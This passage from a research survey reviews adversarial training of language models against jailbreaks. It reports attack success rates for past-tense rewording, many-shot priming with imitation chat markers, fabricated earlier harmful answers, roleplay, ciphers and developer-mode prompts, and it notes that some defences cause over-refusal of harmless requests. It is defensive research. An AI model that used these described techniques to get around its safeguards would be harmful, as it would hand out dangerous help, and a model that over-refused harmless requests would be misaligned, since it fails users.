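| Safety data added to the ordinary examples | Plain requests from HarmBench | WildJailbreak test jailbreaks | Public jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts | Safe prompts from XSTest |
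|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful types | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both plain types | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Both jailbreak types | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

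Training on plain harmful examples taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests, but gave little protection against WildJailbreak's test jailbreaks, which still succeeded 58.2% of the time. Mismatched generalisation would predict this result.

Training on harmful jailbreaks alone had the opposite effect. The model gave harmful answers to only 1.0% of the test jailbreaks but to 32.1% of the plain requests, which ought to be easier to recognise. It also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to treat the form of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse.

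Adding the harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks cut refusals of such prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. More surprisingly, the success rate of attacks with public jailbreak prompts also fell, from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps the harmless examples forced the model to look for the harmful request inside the wrapper, which carries over better than recognising particular wording. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because adding a type of example presumably also gave the model more examples to train on.

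Plain harmless prompts had the smallest effect. Adding them to the plain harmful ones reduced refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, a difference of ten prompts out of 250.

WildJailbreak's test prompts contain new harmful requests from HarmBench, but the researchers wrapped them in tactics from the same 500 groups they used for training, so the 1.7% in the table doesn't measure how well the model resists new kinds of tactics. The public jailbreak prompts are a better test, and their success rate was 14.0%. Even these may not be entirely new to the model, since some of the users whose tactics went into the training data may have copied well-known prompts from the web.

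The variety of jailbreaks in the training data seems to matter more than simply including some. Replacing WildJailbreak with an older collection of public jailbreak prompts lowered the jailbreak success rate from 66.0% to 27.3% on prompts from the same source as that collection, but only from 71.0% to 68.3% on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

Adding more examples helped less after the first few thousand. Training on 20,000 examples from WildJailbreak cut the success rate of its test jailbreaks to 4.3%, and training on 200,000 cut it to 1.7%. The same increase in data cut the success rate of public jailbreak prompts from 22.3% to 14.0%, a larger drop in percentage points. General ability changed little. With all 200,000 safety examples, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers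 to general instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

### Jailbreaks generated by automated attacks

Liu and colleagues used 90% of the requests in AdvBench for training and the other 52 for testing. Their first stage generated strings of tokens like those that GCG finds. GCG can take 20 minutes to produce one such string for a model with 7 billion parameters, so building a large training set this way is slow. To speed this up, the researchers grouped similar requests and searched for one string per group that worked on several requests. They then started the search for each individual request from that string, which cut the average search from 313 steps to 20.

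GPT-4 wrote a safe response to each of the resulting prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these prompt-response pairs. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

The second stage generated fluent jailbreaks, which are closer to the roleplay and hypothetical styles. One language model proposed a strategy, another wrote the jailbreak, and a judge scored the response of the model trained in the first stage. If the attempt failed, the attacker tried again with a record of the earlier attempts. The researchers kept the high-scoring prompts, had GPT-4 write safe responses to them, and fine-tuned the model a second time.

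The tests used two models, Vicuna 13B, which has little safety training, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which has much more. The five attacks were GCG, two methods that evolve human-written jailbreaks (AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer), and two in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request (PAIR and TAP). The table gives average attack success before and after training.

| Test | Model | By refusal strings | By a language-model judge |
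|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks, AdvBench requests | Vicuna 13B | 66.5% → 2.7% | 51.2% → 0.0% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 19.6% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 0.0% |
| Same five attacks, requests from another dataset | Vicuna 13B | 71.6% → 2.6% | 52.2% → 0.2% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 18.4% → 1.2% | 8.2% → 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks from websites and forums | Vicuna 13B | 30.1% → 26.0% | 22.1% → 7.3% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 0.8% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.0% |

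The second test, which the paper calls an "unknown" jailbreak attack, used 100 new harmful requests but the same five attack methods as the first test. The paper's text and table also differ on the success rates for the defended Llama 2 in this test. The text gives 18.40% and 8.20%, which are exactly the figures for the undefended model, while the table gives 1.20% and 0.00%. The table is probably right, because its averages match the results it lists for each attack.

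The refusal-string results have a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to begin its safe responses with phrases such as "As a responsible AI" and "I apologize". Their string-matching judge used the same phrases to recognise refusals, so the model was trained to produce words that would be counted as a success for the defence. The language-model judge gave similar results, which is reassuring, but the researchers had also used it to guide the search for training prompts. A third judge not used in training would have been more convincing.

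The results for AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer are still some evidence that the protection generalized, because these methods build on human-written jailbreaks and work quite differently from the two training stages. GPTFuzzer's success on Vicuna fell from 78.9% to zero by string matching. But the results for jailbreaks from websites and forums are evidence against this. The string-matching rate for Vicuna hardly changed, and the language-model judge still rated 7.3% of them successful. Fine-tuning on ordinary safety data, one of the paper's comparison methods, reduced this to 1.4%, although it had done badly against the five automated attacks. The full method did better only when the researchers also added a short safety instruction to the prompt, which reduced success to 0.7%.

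Each stage seems to have contributed. PAIR's success on AdvBench requests, measured by refusal strings, fell from 34.6% to 9.6% after the first stage and to zero after the second. On requests from the other dataset, it fell from 43% to 24% and then to 3%. Training on strings of tokens therefore gave some protection against fluent attacks, but the model needed the second stage to resist nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues didn't run that stage alone, so it isn't clear whether the fluent examples or the extra round of training made the difference.

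Prompts found by attacking one model also helped protect others. Training on prompts found by attacking Llama 2 7B cut AutoDAN's success rate from 90.4% to zero on Qwen1.5 7B, and from 69.2% to 5.8% on Vicuna 7B. A fixed dataset is therefore more practical, because developers may not need to repeat the compute-intensive search for every model.

The training somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding fell from 34.7 to 32.3 for Vicuna and from 17.4 to 13.8 for Llama 2. Mixing in general instruction data raised them to 40.7 and 35.8, well above the original scores. But the paper doesn't give attack success rates for these mixed versions, so it is unclear whether the extra data weakened the defence. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, a significant omission given what happened to the WildTeaming models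 trained only on harmful prompts.

### What later work changed

Later researchers have tried to cover more of the ways people might phrase a request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that earlier methods focused too much on finding the worst version of each training prompt and too little on choosing the prompts themselves. A model trained this way might resist an elaborate optimised attack but answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense.

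They start with the opening of a harmful answer and generate prompts that could have led to it, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a passage as well as after it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest attack on Llama 3 8B from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective ones left the success rate at 61%.

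The inner search now takes less computation too. Hu and colleagues make small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, instead of looking for actual words that break it. They adopted this technique from earlier work and tested its effect. An attack that tries many random alterations of the prompt succeeded on 88% of requests against a version trained on the generated prompts without this search, and on none against the version trained with it. Wide coverage and a search for the worst case therefore seem to protect against different attacks.

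With both parts in place, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% for the next-best method. Nearly all of this advantage came from one attack, which uses the same kind of diffusion model that produced the training prompts. As with the 2024 projects, the best result therefore comes from a test that resembles the training. The other four attacks had success rates of 1% to 4% against the next-best method and 0% to 8% against the new one. The main comparison also has no past-tense attack, although weakness to such attacks was part of the motivation for the work.

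The WildTeaming experiments used ordinary conversations as further examples for the model to imitate. Hu and colleagues instead penalise the model if its predictions on ordinary conversations move away from those it made before the training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues do something similar, but the model writes the responses itself.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also generate new attacks against the latest version of the model in each round, which is closer to the full two-level objective. They argue that better prompts aren't enough if the training response is always a fixed refusal. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in that refusal, so it doesn't measure what the model would do after starting to comply. They prove that two models can have the same loss even if one always stops after starting to comply and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions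 in different situations can vary independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all of these predictions, so training on refusals could still affect later parts of an answer.

They found the weakness in practice in a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained with Hu and colleagues' method. The model became much less likely to refuse when they supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Their solution is to train the model to match its own behaviour on the plain request instead of a written refusal. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same target, with only 100 harmful requests and their jailbreak versions as training data.

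## How well does the training work against each style?

A model trained on one style of jailbreak usually learns to refuse new harmful requests in that style, and a few hundred examples can be enough. The evidence is good for priming and for requests reworded as questions about the past. It is limited for roleplay, because most training sets mix several styles, and for encoding, because researchers test models against it far more often than they train on it.

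### Questions about the past and the future

Putting a harmful request into the past tense is about as simple as a wrapper can be. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, measured how well it worked on ten models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as a question about how people did the thing in the past. Each request got up to 20 rewordings, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about the future. These are the success rates according to a GPT-4 judge:

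| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise on GPT-4o, since a single past-tense question succeeded 57% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 73% with a rule-based judge and 65% with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Llama 3 70B's judgments closely matched those of human experts in the JailbreakBench tests, so 65% may be closer to the true rate.

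*JailMeter* (2026) gives another reason to prefer the lower figure. It applied the past-tense study's scoring method, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, to its own labelled set of jailbreak answers. Only 40% of the answers that this judge counted as successes met *JailMeter*'s standard of a complete answer to the original request. With twenty attempts per request, a judge also has twenty chances to make this mistake. But *JailMeter*'s set covers many kinds of jailbreak, and the past-tense study used a stronger model as its judge, so the 40% can't be used to correct the 88%.

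The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which a model can learn to refuse in any tense. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. Questions about history tend to draw out general knowledge, so the attack is better for getting a method than a finished text.

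The researchers offer two possible reasons why the future tense works less well. Safety training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The researchers didn't test either explanation, but both are compatible with mismatched generalisation.

R2D2 is the most instructive model in the table because Mazeika and colleagues had already adversarially trained it, by training the Zephyr model against GCG. That training gave no visible protection against changing a request's tense. The tense change had a higher success rate on R2D2 than on any of the other nine models, in both tenses, although R2D2 also answered the most plain requests.

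OpenAI's models show the same gap between a known attack and a new one. Strings that GCG had found by attacking Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. Llama 3 70B judged the responses to both attacks.

OpenAI had trained the two o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering. In successful jailbreaks, the summary of the reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, followed by the justification that the question was historical. The o1 models' answers tended to be less specific than those of other models, and some were too general to help an attacker much. A separate OpenAI filter blocked 78% of the plain requests before they reached the o1 models, but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

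### Training on past-tense questions

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried the obvious remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 50 of the 100 requests, produced 394 past-tense versions and paired each with the same one-sentence refusal. The other 50 requests were for testing. They kept the 394 refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mix. If refusals make up a share s of the data, the number of ordinary conversations is

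394 × (1 − s) ÷ s

At 5%, that is 394 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 7,486. The table gives the approximate number for each mix, followed by the results.

| Refusals in the data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, Llama 3 70B judge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,306 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,486 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
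| 10% | 3,546 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 919 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Past-tense attacks stopped working once refusals reached 5% of the training data. Removing more ordinary conversations beyond that point gave no further protection and only made the model refuse more harmless requests. The 2% mix may be the most useful of the four. The model trained on it refused 6% of harmless requests and answered 24% of past-tense attacks, compared with 19% and 27% for Llama 3 8B without extra training.

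With 50 test requests, 2% is a single request, so the differences between the last three rows of attack results aren't meaningful. The figures for the original model include odd percentages, which 50 requests can't produce, so they probably come from all 100 requests. That makes the comparison slightly inexact, but not enough to explain a fall from 74% to zero.

A more important weakness is that the harmless test requests were not in the past tense. Every past-tense example in the training data ended in a refusal, and the rest of the data was general conversation, so the model had no examples from which to learn the difference between harmful and harmless questions about history. It may therefore have become reluctant to answer questions about how people did things in the past, and this test wouldn't have detected that. The WildTeaming experiments suggest that adding harmless past-tense questions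 to the training data would help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't try this, although they expected more data to improve the trade-off.

### Later models and the past tense

The past-tense weakness was still there in models released a year or more later. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful requests about matters such as fraud, exam cheating and home-made guns in Nigeria, put each into English and Hausa and into several time frames, and sent them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Past-tense questions got an unsafe answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the present tense and 42.8% for the future. The future tense was safer than a plain request, whereas in 2024 it raised the attack success rate on every model tested.

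The baseline was 60%, so the models were already willing to answer many of these requests. Some, such as how students cheat in exams, are questions a teacher might well ask. The results for GPT-5.1 in English are more informative because it refused more of the plain requests. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 38.3% for requests in the present tense to 83.3% for requests in the past tense.

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, compared the past tense with other styles on the same 11 models. They used 100 harmful requests, sent each wrapped request once and added no training. These are the success rates for five of the models and the average for all 11:

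| Wrapper | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense question | 61% | 45% | 61% | 73% | 35% | 57% |
| Request for a scene in a novel | 26% | 26% | 1% | 74% | 88% | 54% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 68% | 5% | 8% | 75% | 100% | 52% |
| Cipher | 54% | 3% | 1% | 76% | 89% | 49% |
| Pretended "developer mode" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 9% | 10% |

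On average, four of the five wrappers worked about equally well, but results differed sharply between models. On o3, the past tense succeeded 61% of the time and nothing else in the table exceeded 8%. OpenAI may have trained the model against well-known fiction, roleplay and cipher prompts but not against historical questions. Xu and colleagues had no information about the training data, so this is only a guess. Their judge also counted an attack as successful if the response contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, and an ordinary answer about history can easily meet that standard.

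They also gave each model a short set of instructions for spotting harmful requests and used it as a filter. The filters let through 75% of the past-tense questions, but only 16% of the cipher prompts, 3% of the nested fiction and fewer than 1% of the developer-mode prompts. A past-tense question has no strange form to recognise. This probably makes it harder to train against without side effects, because a model that became more likely to refuse past-tense questions would turn away many harmless ones, whereas few harmless requests are written in a given cipher.

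Neither study tested a model released in 2026. *JailMeter* found that newer models in the Llama and GPT families resisted jailbreaks better overall, so past-tense jailbreaks may succeed less often now.

### Priming with many examples

As the number of examples in a priming jailbreak grows, a harmful answer to the last question becomes more likely in a regular way. If L is the average negative log-probability per token of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, the relationship is approximately

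L = C × n^(−α)

A larger C means the model starts out less likely to give the harmful answer, and a larger α means each added example has more effect. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line with slope −α.

Anil and colleagues, who described the attack in 2024, found that fine-tuning raised C but left α unchanged. This would limit what adversarial tuning can achieve. An attacker needs (C ÷ L*)^(1/α) examples to bring L down to L*, the level at which the jailbreak succeeds. If α were 0.5, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which is only a small obstacle when a prompt can hold hundreds. If training could bring α down to zero, adding examples would no longer help.

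Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training can change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were priming prompts with 8 to 65 bad exchanges, in which the assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Each prompt ended with an appropriate reply, and they trained the model only on that reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

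They combined this with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and a company that hosts a model can strip these markers from anything a user types. An attacker then has to use imitations. Half of the priming prompts in the training data used real markers and half used imitations.

On one set of harmful questions, the slope after fine-tuning was −0.011, half as steep as the −0.022 slope with input cleaning alone. On the other three test sets, the slope was between 0.001 and 0.010, so more examples no longer made a bad answer more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because they included imitation markers in training. Without the markers, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

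To see how this affected actual answers, they used the longest prompts they could reliably fit, which had 48 examples for most sets and 28 for one. Two language models judged the replies to 100 of these prompts per set. The table gives the share of replies judged inappropriate, averaged over the two models.

| Test set | Original model | Input cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
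| Harmful questions, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, same source as training | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, including two whose questions came from sources not used in training. For harmful questions, input cleaning did just as well with no training. The main reasons to fine-tune are the insults, which cleaning only partly prevented, and models whose weights anyone can download, where nobody can enforce cleaning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small doesn't recognise imitation markers as a conversation. A larger one might, and cleaning would then protect it less.

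The main limitation is the length of the prompts. On the one set where the slope was still negative, the researchers projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or some 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a prompt that long, but the researchers ruled this out because they took the model's limit to be 8,192. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at that length.

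The fine-tuned model still learned from harmless examples in a prompt as well as before. In long ordinary conversations, the style of its replies changed somewhat, and the judges preferred the original model's replies about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

### Priming with a harmful earlier answer

By 2025, prompts with many examples were no longer a strong attack on most models. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that these prompts succeeded on an average of 6.7% of HarmBench requests across eight models, and on none for GPT-4.1. The prompts contained 128 examples for most of the models, but only 16 for two Llama models.

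Miao and colleagues made priming more effective by inventing a short earlier exchange on the same topic, in which the assistant had already given a mildly harmful answer, and following it with a request to continue. With up to three such conversations per request, the attack's average success rate was 94.8% when the earlier answer was complete and 89.1% when it was an outline.

The content of the earlier answer mattered more than its compliant tone. With one conversation per request, the attack succeeded 78.7% of the time with the full earlier answer. Replacing that answer with only a compliant opening sentence reduced the success rate to 40.5%. The priming therefore works partly by giving the model harmful material to build on, so training a model to resist compliant openings would probably not be enough.

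Miao and colleagues suspected that safety training rarely includes conversations in which something unsafe has already appeared and the model still has to respond safely. They created 1,000 of these conversations from 600 harmful instructions, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and had GPT-4.1 write a refusal for each. They kept only conversations that had succeeded as attacks on Llama 3 70B. They added 2,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the mixture. As in the many-example study, they trained the model only on the final refusal, so it never learned to produce the harmful text before it.

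Training reduced the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 8.5% when the earlier answer was complete, and from 76.0% to 2.0% when it was an outline. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts, reduced these rates only to 48.0% and 47.0%. A gradual multi-turn attack that wasn't in the training data also became less successful, but still worked on 34.5% of requests.

These are large effects from a small dataset, which Miao and colleagues released with their code. The test requests were new, but the same method generated the training and test conversations, so the results measure resistance to only one kind of priming. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but the researchers did not test harmless requests that follow something unsafe in a conversation, such as a user asking why the previous answer was dangerous. In the training data, a refusal followed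 every unsafe earlier answer, so a model could reach the same success rates by refusing to continue any conversation that contains an unsafe answer.

### Roleplay and fiction

Ordinary safety training left the four small models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested highly vulnerable to roleplay. Larger and newer systems resist it better, but roleplay is still among the most effective attacks on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, found the highest average success rates for roleplay and fixed templates and for wrappers that impose a structure on the request. Across all its attacks, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 14.8% to 22.7%, depending on the type of harm.

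It is hard to tell how much training on roleplay helps. The WildTeaming data contains many roleplay prompts, but a typical prompt combines several tactics, and the results don't separate them. The fluent jailbreaks in Liu and colleagues' second training stage have the same problem. The closest thing to a direct test is Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in which Claude v1.3 resisted popular roleplay prompts, but there is no figure for the same model before Anthropic's roleplay training.

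The developer-mode results in Xu and colleagues' comparison are consistent with this. The fixed prompt, which had been public for some time, failed on nearly every request to the OpenAI models but succeeded on 72% of requests to GLM-4.5, a Chinese model. Resistance to a famous prompt is weak evidence that a model resists roleplay in general. On GPT-4o, for example, the developer-mode prompt never worked, but nested fictional scenes succeeded 68% of the time.

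Two other methods have separate results for roleplay or fiction, but neither result isolates the effect of training on that style. *EnchTable* (2025) transfers safety training to models that developers have fine-tuned for other purposes. Safety-trained models gave unsafe answers to 30–60% of requests rewritten as roleplay, slang or misspelt text, and EnchTable reduced this to below 10%. It doesn't train on roleplay prompts, so examples of the style may not always be necessary. But these rewrites are probably milder than a typical roleplay jailbreak, which has elaborate characters and rules.

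*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to summarise its intended answer and check the summary for harm before responding. The check wrongly approved a harmful summary for 0.3% of prompts that used nested fiction, compared with 8.0% of prompts that another model had rewritten automatically. Harm hidden in fiction may be easy to detect once the model has summarised its intended answer. These figures cover only one way the method can fail and are not attack success rates.

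### Encoding

Xu and colleagues tested a cipher on 11 models and Miao and colleagues tested one on eight, but neither group trained a model on encoded requests. Their test results are also hard to compare. Both groups used a method called CipherChat, which succeeded on GPT-4o 54% of the time in one study and 10% in the other. The groups used different requests, and Miao and colleagues counted only answers that got the highest harm score, while Xu and colleagues' judge was much more lenient.

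*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) did train on an encoding, a standard code that represents each character as a number. Before training, requests in this code succeeded 75.8% of the time. The rate fell to 13.4% after one pass through the safety data and to zero after two. Success with an encoding that was not in the training data also fell after the first pass, but stayed higher. So for the code in the training data, the gap that mismatched generalisation predicts closes quickly.

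The paper concludes that blocking new encodings unavoidably makes a model less helpful. One set of experiments can't establish that, but there are good reasons to worry about such a trade-off. A model could bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything written in a given encoding, and as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out, over-refusal tests on plain text wouldn't reveal this.

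A model might also stop answering encoded requests because it can no longer read them. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned three small models to play characters and found that they unexpectedly became much more resistant to two attacks based on ciphers and computer code. The training seemed to disrupt the models' ability to handle such text, and the paper recommends that future work preserve skills such as interpreting code. *JailMeter* likewise found that small models sometimes seem safer than large ones because they can't follow a complicated jailbreak. A similar inability may explain why CipherChat never succeeded on Llama 3 8B in Miao and colleagues' tests, although they think the model recognised the cipher and refused. Asking a model to decode a few harmless sentences before and after training would help to show whether it is refusing encoded requests or can't read them.

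### The styles side by side

The table lists the most direct test of training against each style. The tests used different models, judges and numbers of attempts, so the results show how much each attack's success rate fell but not which style is easiest to defend against.

| Style | Study | Training data | Attack success | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: past tense | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 394 past-tense requests with refusals, as 2% or 5% of the data | 74% → 24% at 2%; 74% → 0% at 5% | GPT-3.5 Turbo; 50 new requests; up to 20 attempts; over-refusal rose from 3% to 6% and 22% |
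| Priming: many examples | Ackerman and Panickssery | About 4,000 examples, including priming prompts with safe replies | 21.5–45% → 1–4% for harmful questions; 96.5% → 1.5% for insults | Llama 3.1 8B; up to 48 examples in the prompt; no input cleaning |
| Priming: harmful earlier answer | Miao and colleagues | 1,000 primed conversations with refusals and 2,000 ordinary ones | 92.5% → 8.5% (complete answer); 76.0% → 2.0% (outline) | Llama 3 8B; new requests, same attack method; up to three attempts |
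| Roleplay | Wei and colleagues | Anthropic's own, not public | 0% for three prompts and 9% for a fourth; no earlier figure | Claude v1.3; 32 requests; four popular prompts |
| Encoding | *Harmful Prompt Laundering* | Safety examples in one numeric character code | 75.8% → 13.4% after one pass → 0% after two | Same code in training and testing |

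## What should the model be trained to answer?

Most of the experiments so far paired each jailbreak with a refusal that a person or another model had written in advance. Developers can also choose other targets, meaning the responses that training makes more likely. They can train a model to break off a harmful answer partway through, to reason about a request before answering, or to treat a request wrapped in a jailbreak as it treats the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on jailbreaks with several targets, and average attack success afterwards ranged from 5.7% to 38.1%.

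### A fixed refusal

A fixed refusal is the easiest training target to write. A developer with ten wrapped versions of the request for a forged doctor's note needs only one response and can train the model to give it to all ten. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a single refusal sentence for all their past-tense questions.

The main weakness is that the model gets little practice at stopping once it has begun to comply. The response also stays the same when the developer's rules change. If a company decides that its model may explain in general terms how people forge documents, training on old refusals will still teach it to refuse.

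### A refusal that can begin late

Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the model practice at stopping. Each harmful request x comes with two responses, a safe one, y, and a harmful one, h. Training has two parts:

1. Cut the harmful response after a random number of tokens, k, and put the safe response after the fragment. Train the model only on the safe response, so that it learns to recover from the fragment but not to write it.
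2. Let the model read the whole harmful response. At every position, raise the probability that the next token is the first word of a refusal.

In simplified form, the loss is

loss = −log p(y | x, first k tokens of h) − Σ log p(first word of a refusal | x, first t tokens of h)

The first part contains only one switch from harm to refusal per example. The second sums over every position t in the harmful response, so it adds a switch at each one. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model about 200 chances to learn to stop.

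*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) tested a closely related method against priming jailbreaks that supply the opening words of an answer. A frozen copy of the model receives the plain request and predicts the first token of its answer. The model being trained receives the same request followed by a compliant opening. At each position in that opening, training moves the model's next-token prediction towards the frozen copy's first-token prediction. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model becomes likely to begin a refusal at any point in the opening. Training also included a small loss on ordinary examples of refusals.

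They measured how much the supplied opening raised compliance with 50 AdvBench requests. Before training, it raised compliance by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. After training, it added nothing for either model. Llama's score on a general ability test fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%. However, a model that answered every harmful request, with or without the opening, would also show no increase, so the result implies safety only if the model refuses the requests without the opening. A model could also learn to abandon harmless answers partway through, which the test of harmful requests wouldn't detect.

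### Reasoning before the answer

When the target includes reasoning, each training example has a passage of reasoning, r, between the wrapped prompt x̃ and the answer y. The loss then has two parts:

−log p(r, y | x̃) = −log p(r | x̃) − log p(y | x̃, r)

The model is trained to work out what a request is for, then answer accordingly. If a user asks for a play that includes a forged doctor's note, the model might reason that the script would contain a usable forgery, then offer to write the scene without the note. Developers hope the model will also look for the underlying request when it is disguised in unfamiliar ways.

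OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, first gives a model a request and the text of the relevant safety policy. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. Fine-tuning then uses the request, reasoning and answer but leaves out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers.

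The o1 models had this training, but they still gave harmful answers to past-tense questions, often after noting the possible harm in their reasoning. Training on reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise a harmful request, but it doesn't ensure that the model acts on that recognition when it answers.

### The model's own answer to the plain request

A model that refuses the plain request for a forged note has already written a suitable response to the same request inside a play. Consistency training uses that response as the target. Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks as follows:

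1. Start with plain harmful requests, in this case from HarmBench, and wrap each one in several ways. Some wrappers asked for roleplay, some added text before or after the request, and some hid it in a long list of harmless requests.
2. Have the current model answer both the plain and the wrapped versions.
3. Keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain request and answers the wrapped one.
4. Fine-tune the model for one pass over the data, with the wrapped request as the prompt and the refusal of the plain request as the response.

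The filter in step 3 left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily each model refused. It removed cases where the model's answer to the plain request was harmful, and cases where the wrapper didn't work, so there was nothing to correct. As a result, every remaining example ends in a refusal.

The loss in step 4 is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

output loss = −log p(y | x̃), where y is the original model's answer to x

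Here x is the plain request and x̃ is the wrapped one. This method differs from training on a fixed refusal only in where y comes from. Other researchers had invented it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinions, and called it Bias-Augmented Consistency Training. A plainer name is "output consistency."

The same pairs also work for preference optimisation. The model's answer to the plain request becomes the preferred response to the wrapped prompt, and its answer to the wrapped prompt becomes the rejected one. This also trains the model directly against the harmful answer.

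Training for output consistency alone still mainly teaches the model how to begin its answer. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining it with late refusals, where the answer to the plain request is inserted at a random point in the harmful answer to the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They did not test the combination.

### Matching internal activations

Consistency training can also act on the model's hidden states as it reads the prompt. Irpan and colleagues first used a temporary edit to test whether this could work. They recorded the hidden states of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read a plain multiple-choice question. They copied those states into the model while it read the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer. Without the edit, the model avoided following the hint 49% of the time. Copying the states at a single layer raised this to 65%, and copying them at every layer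 raised it to 86%.

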